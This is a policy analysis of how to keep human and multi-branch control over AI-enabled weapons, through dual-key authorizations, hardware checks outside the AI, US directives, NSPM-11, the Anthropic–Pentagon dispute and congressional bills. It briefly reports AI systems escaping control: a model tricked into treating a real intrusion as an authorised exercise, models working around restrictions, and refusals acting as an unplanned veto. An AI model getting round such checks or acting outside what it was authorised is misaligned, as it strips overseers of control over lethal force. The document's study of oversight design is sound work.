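The authorities could keep control of the rarest and most dangerous decisions. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose that armed forces designate certain kinds of attack as "conjunctive". Such an attack would need approval from several officers, each with a separately managed checking system, so compromising one system would not be enough to authorize a strike. If 2 percent of 1,000 daily targets were in this class, the officers would have 20 decisions a day, or one every 72 minutes. But someone must first recognize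 that a target belongs to the class. If an AI system mistook a hospital for a warehouse, it would not request the extra approval.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* goes further and proposes that a model's output should never trigger force directly. A person would have to approve every strike and keep up with the same pace.

Michael Santoro, a management professor, thinks that last-minute human approval is worth less than people assume. In a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, he imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, but any particular white van may be harmless or full of explosives. He argues that if soldiers can tell the difference from systematic clues, software could use the same clues, and if they rely on intuition, stress and fatigue make it unreliable. Santoro concludes that governments should decide in advance how to balance missed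 threats against harm to civilians, and that operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing instead of second-guessing each strike.

Santoro's argument is persuasive when the operator has no more information than the machine, and weaker when the operator has more, for example because nearby soldiers have just reported children climbing into the van. But how to balance missed threats against civilian deaths is a political choice as well as a technical one, and a rule could reasonably require separate authorities to agree on it before a mission begins.

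### A check outside the AI

A mission authorization has no effect unless something compares what a machine is about to do with what the authorities signed. Burak Oktenli, who researches authority in autonomous systems, called for such a check in another 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute. American policy requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Oktenli objects that it provides no mechanism to ensure anyone exercises this judgment before a machine acts.

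Oktenli describes three ways a machine can escape its commander's authority. It may finish an action before a supervisor can react. It may cause serious harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. Or an enemy who controls the information it receives may trick it into treating a forbidden action as allowed. In 2025, attackers tricked an AI model into treating a real intrusion into about thirty organisations as an authorised exercise.

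The proposed check would sit outside the AI, between its decisions and its actions, preferably in hardware the AI does not control. Before a high-stakes action, the machine would wait a limited time for approval and abort if none came. The approval needed would depend on what the action might harm. A drone could move to a new position by itself, but would need a person's approval to attack near protected civilian buildings. The check could allow an action, refer the decision to a person, delay the action or abort it.

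The idea is older than Oktenli's essay. In 2021 the Department of Defense's safety guide recommended "deterministic checkpoints", at which a person or simple, predictable software reviews what a less predictable AI system plans to do. Engineers can test the simple software much more thoroughly than the AI.

Work on civilian AI supports keeping the lock separate from the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses a model's instructions and training to reduce the number of forbidden actions it attempts, but leaves the final decision to a separate control. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's models sometimes worked around restrictions that year, so a lock has to work even when the model tries to get around it.

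Oktenli's check is less effective against harm that builds up over many steps, because it is applied to each action based on what that action might affect. A limit on the total harm would help, and Blycha and colleagues suggest ceilings for a whole group of machines.

The check also enforces "the commander's authority", so it restrains the machine but not the commander. It resembles a permissive action link whose code the commander holds. To divide authority as well, the check would have to require a signature that the commander cannot supply.

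### Choices that software makes before anyone approves

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University think approval just before a strike comes too late. By then, they argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person who approves the strike few options. Requiring approval for each earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive.

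Approving whole missions reduces this problem but does not remove it. If AI software in the defence ministry drafts three plans and recommends one, both authorities may sign it without learning about a fourth plan that would have put fewer civilians at risk. The legislature would then be approving a choice that the ministry's software had largely made. To avoid this, the legislature would need its own analysts with access to the underlying intelligence as well as the finished plan.

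Annett and Giordano propose building the commander's intent into the software from the start. Their model sorts a machine's behaviour by how quickly it changes, from slow-changing objectives and policy limits to fast-changing reactions to events. A weighting function strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the conditions. The slow-changing limits would dominate in calm conditions, but the machine would have more freedom to react in a fast-changing fight.

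They describe the model but report no test of it. Graded influence suits some limits better than others. It might help a drone balance caution against speed, but a ban on operating inside the country should not weaken because a fight has become intense. Signatures are better for such limits because they are either valid or not. If weights shape most of a machine's decisions, the people who set them hold much of the power, so two authorities that sign the mission but leave the weights to the commander divide only part of that power.

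### A hypothetical drone unit

The following example is hypothetical. A country keeps 40 armed drones near its border. They accept only a mission authorization that both the defence ministry and a committee of the legislature have signed. One day's authorization has these limits:

- Purpose: stop armed vehicles that cross the border.
- Area: a strip 60 kilometres long, reaching 10 kilometres into the country.
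- Weapons: small guided missiles, no more than 12 in total.
- Hours: 6 a.m. to 6 p.m.

Each drone contains a small computer, separate from the AI, that checks the signatures and controls the missile release. Blycha and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a fictional mountain rescue drone. A planner pairs each paragraph of an ordinary written order with an exact rule, and dedicated hardware in the drone tests every manoeuvre against the rules, even without a radio link. They leave the system's use in lethal weapons to a later paper.

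On an ordinary day, the computer can check the drone's position, the time, the type of weapon and the number of missiles it has fired. It cannot check the purpose, because only the AI can tell whether a vehicle is armed. Suppose 300 unarmed vehicles cross the border each day and the AI mistakes one in 1,000 for an armed one. It will make this mistake about once every three days, and each resulting strike will fall within the signed limits. The committee could require the AI to be more certain that a vehicle is armed, but more armed vehicles would then get through. Santoro wants governments to settle this trade-off in advance. Under the signed approval, the AI or the unit's commander also still chooses which vehicles to follow and how closely.

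The country then suffers a surprise attack at 4 a.m., when no authorization is in force. If it takes 20 minutes to wake the officials and get both signatures, enemy drones flying at 150 kilometres an hour will be 50 kilometres inside the country. The two authorities could avoid this delay by signing a standing authorization in advance that allows the unit to shoot down incoming missiles and uncrewed aircraft over the country's own territory. A counterattack across the border would still need new signatures.

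The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) makes a comparable exception. It exempts weapons from special review by senior officials if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, an operator supervises them, and they target equipment rather than people. In the hypothetical unit, a false alarm would mostly destroy machines, unless the AI mistook an airliner for a missile. But the decision that an attack has begun would not require the signatures. The commander would make it, or it would follow automatically from sensor readings, much as Eisenhower's commanders could have decided for themselves that the time had come to use nuclear weapons.

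On another day, the enemy jams the radio link at 11 a.m. The drones' authorization is valid until 6 p.m., so they can continue operating. At noon the committee learns that refugees are using the border roads and withdraws its approval. The withdrawal cannot reach the drones, which may go on striking vehicles for six hours without the committee's consent. Blycha and colleagues' system has the same weakness, because a revocation reaches the machine only when the link returns, although the machine's authority still ends at the limits in the plan.

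The authorities could issue a new authorization every hour, so that any withdrawal would take effect within an hour. But the enemy could then disarm the unit by jamming it for an hour. The length of an authorization is therefore a tradeoff within the always/never problem, since a longer one makes the unit more likely to work when its use is approved but lets it operate for longer after approval is withdrawn.

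A lost link also makes the limit of 12 missiles hard to enforce. If each drone carries two, the unit has 80, and a drone out of contact has no count of how many the others have fired. The unit could guarantee the limit by unlocking one missile on each of 12 drones before take-off, but the drone closest to an armed vehicle might then have no unlocked missile. The other limits depend on the drone's clock and position estimate, which may become unreliable if the enemy also jams satellite navigation.

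When the authorization expires at 6 p.m., the computer locks the drone's missiles but lets it fly home, since a drone can't switch off in midair. The Department of Defense's directive similarly requires an autonomous weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or request an operator's input before continuing.

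### Who may change the software

In the hypothetical unit's last test, a contractor updates the AI's software to improve its ability to recognise armed vehicles, but the new version also classifies pickup trucks with metal frames on the back as armed. The next morning the two authorities sign an approval with the same wording as before, but the drones now treat more vehicles as targets.

The Department of Defense's safety guide says that machines that learn should not act on new behaviour until someone has validated it, because whatever they learn after testing invalidates the test. The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms or intended targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Smaller changes need testing, but not a new review. Someone inside the department therefore has to judge whether a change is large enough to need the senior officials'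 approval.

In the hypothetical unit, the authorities could name the exact software version in the authorization. The checking computer would calculate a digital fingerprint of the installed version and lock the missiles if it did not match that of the authorized version. Blycha and colleagues propose a similar check, in which a machine can lose its authority after an unauthorized change. Their system detects the change at the next scheduled verification, so a machine could act on altered software until then. They say the remaining work includes a formal specification, an analysis of likely attacks and practical tests.

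A fingerprint shows that the software has changed but not whether the change is acceptable, so someone has to approve new versions. The best-developed template for this comes from AI companies' efforts to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of rules meant to protect against the most capable state attackers. It adapts a US government standard on dual authorization, which requires two authorized people to approve a sensitive action.

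The draft applies the rule especially to operations on the most important models and on the cryptographic keys that protect them. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two approvers must be a "custodian" at the highest of five levels of vetting. Companies would enforce the rule by splitting a secret between the approvers or with software that waits for several approvals. Code must pass testing and carry a digital signature before it can run with direct access to the weights. The government standard also advises organisations to rotate the approvers to make collusion harder, and to consider the rule's risks where safety may depend on an immediate response.

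These rules would make it much harder for one employee to steal or alter a model. But both approvers work for the same company, so the arrangement is closer to the two-person rule than to concurrent approval. The hypothetical country would need one approver from the ministry and another from the legislature. The legislature's approver could learn little by looking at the weights, which are billions of numbers, and would have to rely on test results. If the ministry ran all the tests, a mistake or deception there would mislead both approvers, so the legislature would need its own testers.

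The rule would have to cover more than the AI model. A new list of enemy vehicle types changes what the weapon targets, just as new software does, but a unit might treat it as routine data. The computer that checks approvals needs the strictest protection, so both authorities should have to approve any change to its program or its list of accepted keys.

Requiring both authorities to approve software updates would slow down urgent repairs. If someone discovered a flaw in the signature software during a war, the ministry might ask for the power to install emergency updates by itself. It could then also install a version that accepted the ministry's signature alone. A safer emergency rule would let either authority lock the missiles until both had approved the repair, although the country would have to do without the drones in the meantime.

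## American rules and bills on military AI in 2026

No published American rule requires anyone outside the executive branch to approve an AI force's missions. The rules in force in late 2026 mainly govern which autonomous weapons the armed forces may build and issue to troops, and commanders then choose when to use them. During 2026 Congress considered writing parts of this system into law, and the Pentagon began bringing its drone programmes under one new command.

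### Two reviews before a weapon enters service

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Apart from exempt classes, such as supervised base defences, these weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

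Suppose the Army wants a ground robot that finds and shoots enemy soldiers by itself. At the first review, three officials examine its design and test plans. At the second, they examine the test results and its operators' training. All three must approve the robot each time, so this is multi-party authorization. But once a commander has the robot, he or she can send it on a hundred missions without consulting the officials again.

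All of these officials work in the Pentagon. The Senate confirms their appointments, but the president can remove them without its consent. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the reviews, except the legal one, for urgent military need. The reviews protect the country mainly from weapons that malfunction or escape their operators' control. A robot that reliably does what its commander wants could pass both reviews, and a later commander could still misuse it.

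The directive only sets requirements. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive also leaves a gap because it focuses on weapons, and software such as Maven may not count as an autonomous weapon. Maven can propose hundreds of targets, but a person formally orders each strike. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The senior officials might then have to review it too.

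### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had 90 days to update the directive and must review it every year. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the rules for military AI may stay secret.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest public one. Tan (2026) argued for a modest update of the definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

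Some members of Congress feared that a quick rewrite would weaken the reviews. Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter (Senator Gallego's office, 2026) that hastily fielded weapons could kill American troops or civilians in allied countries. An enemy might trick a weapon into causing such an accident to get the host country to close its bases to American forces. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent this, but did not ask for outside approval of the weapons' use.

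The memorandum leaves little room for approval by authorities outside the chain of command. It defines that chain as "the properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective". A legislator or judge who had to approve the use of an AI force would not belong to that succession. The memorandum does not expressly forbid Congress to require such approval, and it could not override a valid law that required it. But it tells the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command", and officials could easily cite this phrase against a mechanism that let an outsider stop an order.

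The word "lawful" limits what the chain of command may pursue, but the memorandum assigns no outsider to decide what is lawful before a force acts. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so the executive branch itself would have to discipline a commander who ignored it.

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Horowitz, formerly at the Pentagon, and Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official. Horowitz sees more continuity than change between Trump’s memorandum and the Biden memorandum it replaced, and approves of holding human commanders accountable. But he says this works only if the people enforcing accountability respect institutional checks. Nguyen thinks the memorandum leaves open who may set limits on military AI, and wants Congress to set them.

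The memorandum is much clearer about suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system, prevent its use or materially change it without the federal government's "knowledge and approval". As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can make an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

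This rule would stop a supplier from turning off an army's software in the middle of a battle, and it would make it harder to slip a secret loyalty into an update. In effect, a material change needs the agreement of both the company that makes it and the government. However, the memorandum does not require the government's approval to come from more than one official or branch.

### Anthropic as an informal approver

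The demand on suppliers followed the dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's contract terms had come closer than any government rule to giving an outsider a say over how the military used AI.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed many things that ordinary customers were forbidden to do, including offensive cyber operations, but always banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept these two bans.

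The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 between Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

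Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The war with Iran began on 28 February.

Anthropic banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it considered Claude too unreliable and a mistake could be very grave. It defended its surveillance ban by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, so requiring only that uses be lawful was too weak a limit. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

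The Pentagon mainly argued that a company should not control military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and said those decisions did not belong to "unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, claimed that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He wrote the memorandum that justified the supply chain label, and his office is one of the three that must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

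Michael later explained what he meant, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the two bans. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in military decisions.

Such a call would have made the company something like a key holder, and the Pentagon had good reason to object. A commander who needs an answer within minutes should not have to depend on reaching an executive, who might also know little about the operation. Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the military cannot plan with confidence if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

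But Anthropic could not actually block the military's use of Claude. Its bans existed only in a contract, and it could not see how the military used the model. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Michael swore on 17 March that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk of a harmful update, and the government's lawyers eventually said that access to an installed model was not their real concern. Each new model also had to pass tests by the Pentagon and cloud companies before anyone used it for operations.

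A model can refuse a request without anyone at the company deciding to intervene. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude would not answer some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the court saw no sign of malice. Such trained refusals in a weapon could act as an unplanned veto that no key holder could lift quickly. The June memorandum requires military AI to be "steerable, and controllable" and to operate within the law, but does not specify what a system should do if a commander gives it an unlawful order.

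### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic's lawsuits produced opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for the company. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She also held that the supply chain label broke the law Hegseth had relied on, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government's conduct weakened its case. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before labelling it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the label was formally applied, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

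Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another company. She did not rule that a supplier has a right to limit military operations.

The second case concerned a different procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of new technology was his job (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas stressed that AI models are unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box".

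The majority's reasoning about unpredictability could apply to any large AI model. Lin had likewise observed that Claude was no riskier than any other black box, and had concluded that only the government's distrust of Anthropic set Claude apart. She thought a company's public criticism could not justify that distrust. The appeals court gave the secretary's judgment much more weight than she did.

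On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling of 25 September exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. The ruling of 25 September stands in the meantime.

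Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can buy AI from other companies, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department as the relationship with Anthropic broke down. An approver that the executive could not replace would have much more power than a company has, and would need a better claim to that power.

### The bills in Congress

U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also prohibit the department from using AI to track or target people in the United States without a specific legal basis for each person or group, and from letting autonomous weapons use lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

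The defense secretary could waive only the last prohibition, for one weapon system at a time and for up to a year. The secretary would have to decide personally and certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the system was no more likely than a trained human operator to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent". The bill allows renewals of up to a year each and sets no limit on their number.

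The secretary would have to notify Congress within five days of issuing a waiver and give it a detailed account of the system, its tests and where the military meant to use it. At the pace of the Iran war's first day, the armed forces could strike about 5,000 targets before the notice was due. Congress would have no vote on the waiver, and to end it early, Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto.

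The test of commander intent, like the Pentagon's own reviews, does not restrain the commander. A machine that obeyed an order to fire on a lawful protest, and fired accurately, would pass the test.

The Pentagon might seldom need a waiver, because the bill does not define "appropriate" human judgment and the department could decide that its existing level of supervision was appropriate. The bill is firmer about all other uses of AI in autonomous weapons. It would require them to follow the directive "dated January 25, 2023", so Hegseth could not loosen those rules by issuing a new version.

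Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, introduced on 2 June, would go further on nuclear weapons by banning the use of AI to target them, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Targeting comes before the decision to launch, and software used at that stage could narrow the president's options.

The most successful bill came from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, who introduced it on 8 June. Two days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027 that largely adopted their text. The Republican majority accepted it, along with parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The draft would write the 2023 directive's review process into law. It is also meant to clarify the term "human judgment". Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene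 and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets.

Those records could help Congress or a court investigate an unlawful attack, but only after it had happened. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and would have the Pentagon's test office check that weapons work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. Like Slotkin's bill, the draft bans AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang found its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

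The main American rules and proposals give approval to these parties:

| Rule or proposal | Who approves | What they approve | Approver outside the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Three senior Pentagon officials at each review | A type of weapon | None |
| NSPM-11 | The federal government, without naming an official | A supplier's changes to a military AI system | None required |
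| Anthropic's contract terms | Anthropic | Exceptions to two bans on use | A private company |
| Slotkin's bill | The defense secretary | A one-year waiver for a weapon system | None; Congress receives notice |
| Senate committee's draft | The directive's reviewers, by law | A type of weapon | None |

If the reviews were required by statute, a defense secretary could no longer end them by rewriting a directive and would need Congress to repeal the law. Congress would therefore control the review procedure, while the executive would continue to approve each weapon and direct its use.

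The House Armed Services Committee's version, approved on 5 June, leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. The two chambers must agree on one text before the president can sign it, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's AI provisions would become law. No final version appears to have become law by early December 2026. If this Congress does not finish before the next one meets in January, the drafts will lapse and the new Democratic majorities will have to start again.

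### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Senate committee's draft also calls for a robotics and autonomous systems command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced a similar plan on 30 September. He wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work by 1 October 2027 under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it.

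The U.S. Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip forces, and combatant commands use them in operations. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" and to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". One headquarters could then learn quickly from combat and buy what its units need. This arrangement would also put more of the country's armed machines under a single commander, the concentration that the 2025 coup report warned against. The Senate committee's version would keep some separation because its command would employ forces "through other combatant commands", although all of those commanders would still answer to the same president.

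Creating a new combatant command requires a law, so Congress has a say that it lacks over the missions of existing AI forces. The Senate must also confirm the commander. But a vote to create a force is not consent to its later use. Suppose Congress authorizes the command in 2027 because it wants cheap drones to deter China. If a president sends those drones into an American city two years later, the 2027 vote gives Congress no power to stop them. Congress could have refused to create the command, but the country would also have lost the command's legitimate uses.

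Congress's control over the creation of the force may also be weaker than it looks. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo that Project Agincourt's leaders issued on 30 November. The memo sets deadlines of 31 December for talks with Congress about the command's powers and 7 January for sending Trump a choice of commander. According to the memo, if legislation does not come, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

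The secretary can delegate to the command only powers that the secretary already has, and doing so would not replace the law needed to create a combatant command. But the secretary could use existing powers to put much of the buying, training and planning under one office, while existing commands used the machines in battle. The force could then grow even if Congress withheld the command's legal status, unless Congress also withheld the money.

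Congress can still use the Pentagon's request to demand approval locks before most of the force exists. It will lose leverage as the Pentagon finds ways to build the force without new legislation.

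## Can keys reproduce a constitutional division of authority?

If Congress used that leverage, and every machine in the new command arrived with a lock that required signatures from the president, a committee of Congress and a court, three branches would share authority over the force on paper. In *Federalist 48* (1788), one of the essays that argued for adopting the Constitution, James Madison asked whether it was enough to mark the boundaries between the branches and trust "these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". He answered in *Federalist 51* that the officials of each branch also need both "constitutional means" and "personal motives" to resist the others.

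A key requirement is a stronger barrier than a written constitutional rule, because a machine that checks signatures will not operate without them. It lets each key holder refuse to sign, but gives them hardly any motive to do so.

### What a key can supply

A constitutional division of authority provides separately chosen officials, rival interests, public debate, time to reconsider and a legislature that can withdraw funding. Keys can supply some of these, but others must already exist.

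A lock can stop a machine from operating when an independent official refuses approval, which no statute can do by itself, but it cannot make the official independent. The branches of the US government are independent partly because Americans elect the president and Congress separately, and federal judges keep their posts after the president who appointed them has left. Teaching American History's *Federalist No. 51* summarises Madison's rule that, with certain exceptions, the members of one branch should not appoint another's members or set their pay. Madison wrote in *Federalist 51* that if the legislature controlled the salaries of judges or the executive, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". A key holder who relied on the defense department for a salary, a staff and a security clearance would have the same problem.

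Madison expected officials to defend their institution because their own importance depended on its powers. Holding a key adds a little to that motive by giving them a new power to protect. But a senator from the president's party may care more about the party than about the Senate. A technician whose only job is to sign has even less reason to resist, so key holders should be people who already have a stake in the institution they represent.

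Keys cannot ensure public debate, because two officials can sign an order in private without explaining it to anyone. The law could forbid the legislature's key holders to sign before a recorded vote, but open debate about a particular raid would warn the enemy. This requirement therefore suits decisions to start a war or to use the force at home better than decisions about single missions.

A lock can, however, impose a delay that does not depend on any official withstanding pressure. The checking computer could hold an order for 48 hours after the last signature. The delay is useful only if somebody who might object learns of the order in that time, so the system should also notify every key holder.

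Expiry dates could partly substitute for the power of the purse. If every machine locked itself after two years unless both branches renewed its authorization, Congress could end the force by doing nothing. That would restore some of the control Congress lost when the 1904 opinion left equipment outside the two-year limit on army funding. But locks cannot stop the government from buying a second force without locks. Congress can prevent that purchase only by refusing to fund it.

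### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

If three key holders each wrongly approve one bad order in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve one bad order in a thousand. But a single cause could mislead all of them, such as a false intelligence report or an altered screen like the one that deceived Bybit's signers. If there is a 5 percent chance of that, the chance that all three approve a bad order rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051. That is about 51 times as high, almost entirely because of the shared cause.

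NASA's Harry Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, explains that adding backups cannot reduce the risk of failure below the risk from a common cause. Such causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and where they matter, adding more than two or three identical units usually helps little.

The table applies the same reasoning to key holders. It assumes that each holder is reachable in time in 95 percent of emergencies.

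| Rule | Enough holders reachable | Wrongful approval, independent mistakes | Wrongful approval, with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 95% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 of 3 | 86% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 77% | 0.001% | 5.0% |

If mistakes are independent, moving from 3-of-3 to 3-of-5 makes the force much more dependable but raises the risk of wrongful approval more than eightfold. With the shared cause, the same move raises that risk only from 5.1 to 5.8 percent. A country that cannot remove the shared causes therefore loses much readiness by choosing the stricter 3-of-3 rule and gains little protection.

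Addressing the shared cause of error reduces wrongful approvals more than adding key holders does. Jones recommends using components from different manufacturers, separating them and avoiding shared control, power or location. For key holders, this means separate analysts and equipment. If the legislature's own analysts exposed half of the false reports, the shared risk would fall to 2.5 percent, and the risk of wrongful approval under the 3-of-3 rule would fall to about 2.6 percent. Adding even a hundred holders who read the same reports could not reduce the risk that far.

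These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often officials approve bad military orders. Failures to reach the key holders can also share a cause. For example, an attack that cut the capital's communications could make all five unreachable at once.

### How added safeguards can backfire

Scott Sagan argues that extra safeguards can fail to help and can even make a system more dangerous. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned against the obvious response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, posting more guards at nuclear sites.

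Sagan's argument also covers shared failures, which he illustrates with aircraft engines in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A second engine keeps a plane flying if the first one stops, but any engine can also explode and destroy the others. Sagan assumes that 40 percent of engine failures do this. If each engine also failed on 1 percent of flights, far more often than real engines do, a plane with three engines would lose all power more often than a plane with one. The rate would be 1 percent of flights with one engine, about 0.8 percent with two, and about 1.2 percent with three.

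An extra key holder whose approval is always required cannot cause a wrongful approval alone. But each new holder might leak the plan, and an intruder might use that holder's computer to reach the approval software that all the holders share.

People may also shirk when they know that others are checking, as the crews at Minot did. But shirking among key holders would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of requiring several approvals. If three careless holders each independently approved 30 percent of bad orders, all three would approve only 2.7 percent of them, which is better than one careful holder who approves 10 percent. The three would do worse than the careful holder only if each approved more than about 46 percent of bad orders.

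Sagan's remaining concern is overconfidence. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened two seals, called O-rings, in a booster joint. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer first supported a postponement, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the second ring backed up the first, but the cold disabled both. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead blames the decision on procedures that had led NASA to accept such risks, and the official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch. If Sagan is right, a legislature could make a similar mistake by paying for a much larger AI force because it trusted the lock.

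Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) treats Sagan's argument as a warning, not as proof that more guards do harm. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead cuts the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value, Bunn finds that the force never collapses. With a 5 percent cut, the force soon becomes almost fully effective as it grows. No public data show which assumption is right. Bunn adds that a larger staff can keep two people on every critical task.

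*How a System Backfires* simulates all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Security fell when new guards included infiltrators and supervision did not keep pace. Shirking alone wasted effort without making the site less secure, though it made infiltration worse. Overconfidence alone did not reverse the gains from adding guards, but it left the site with a smaller safety margin. Security recovered when supervision grew along with the guard force. Ghaffarzadegan chose the model's numbers instead of measuring them, so the simulation supports Sagan's logic without showing how large the effects are.

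### Dismissing the people who refuse

These calculations assume that a key holder who refuses stays in the job. If one person can replace the other holders at will, that person effectively controls all three keys. Suppose a president holds one key and can keep replacing the other two holders until both agree to sign. If each candidate has a one-in-ten chance of approving a bad order, the first two holders will both approve it 1 percent of the time. If the president can try ten people in each post, the chance of getting both approvals rises to 42 percent. A president who chose candidates for their loyalty would need far fewer attempts.

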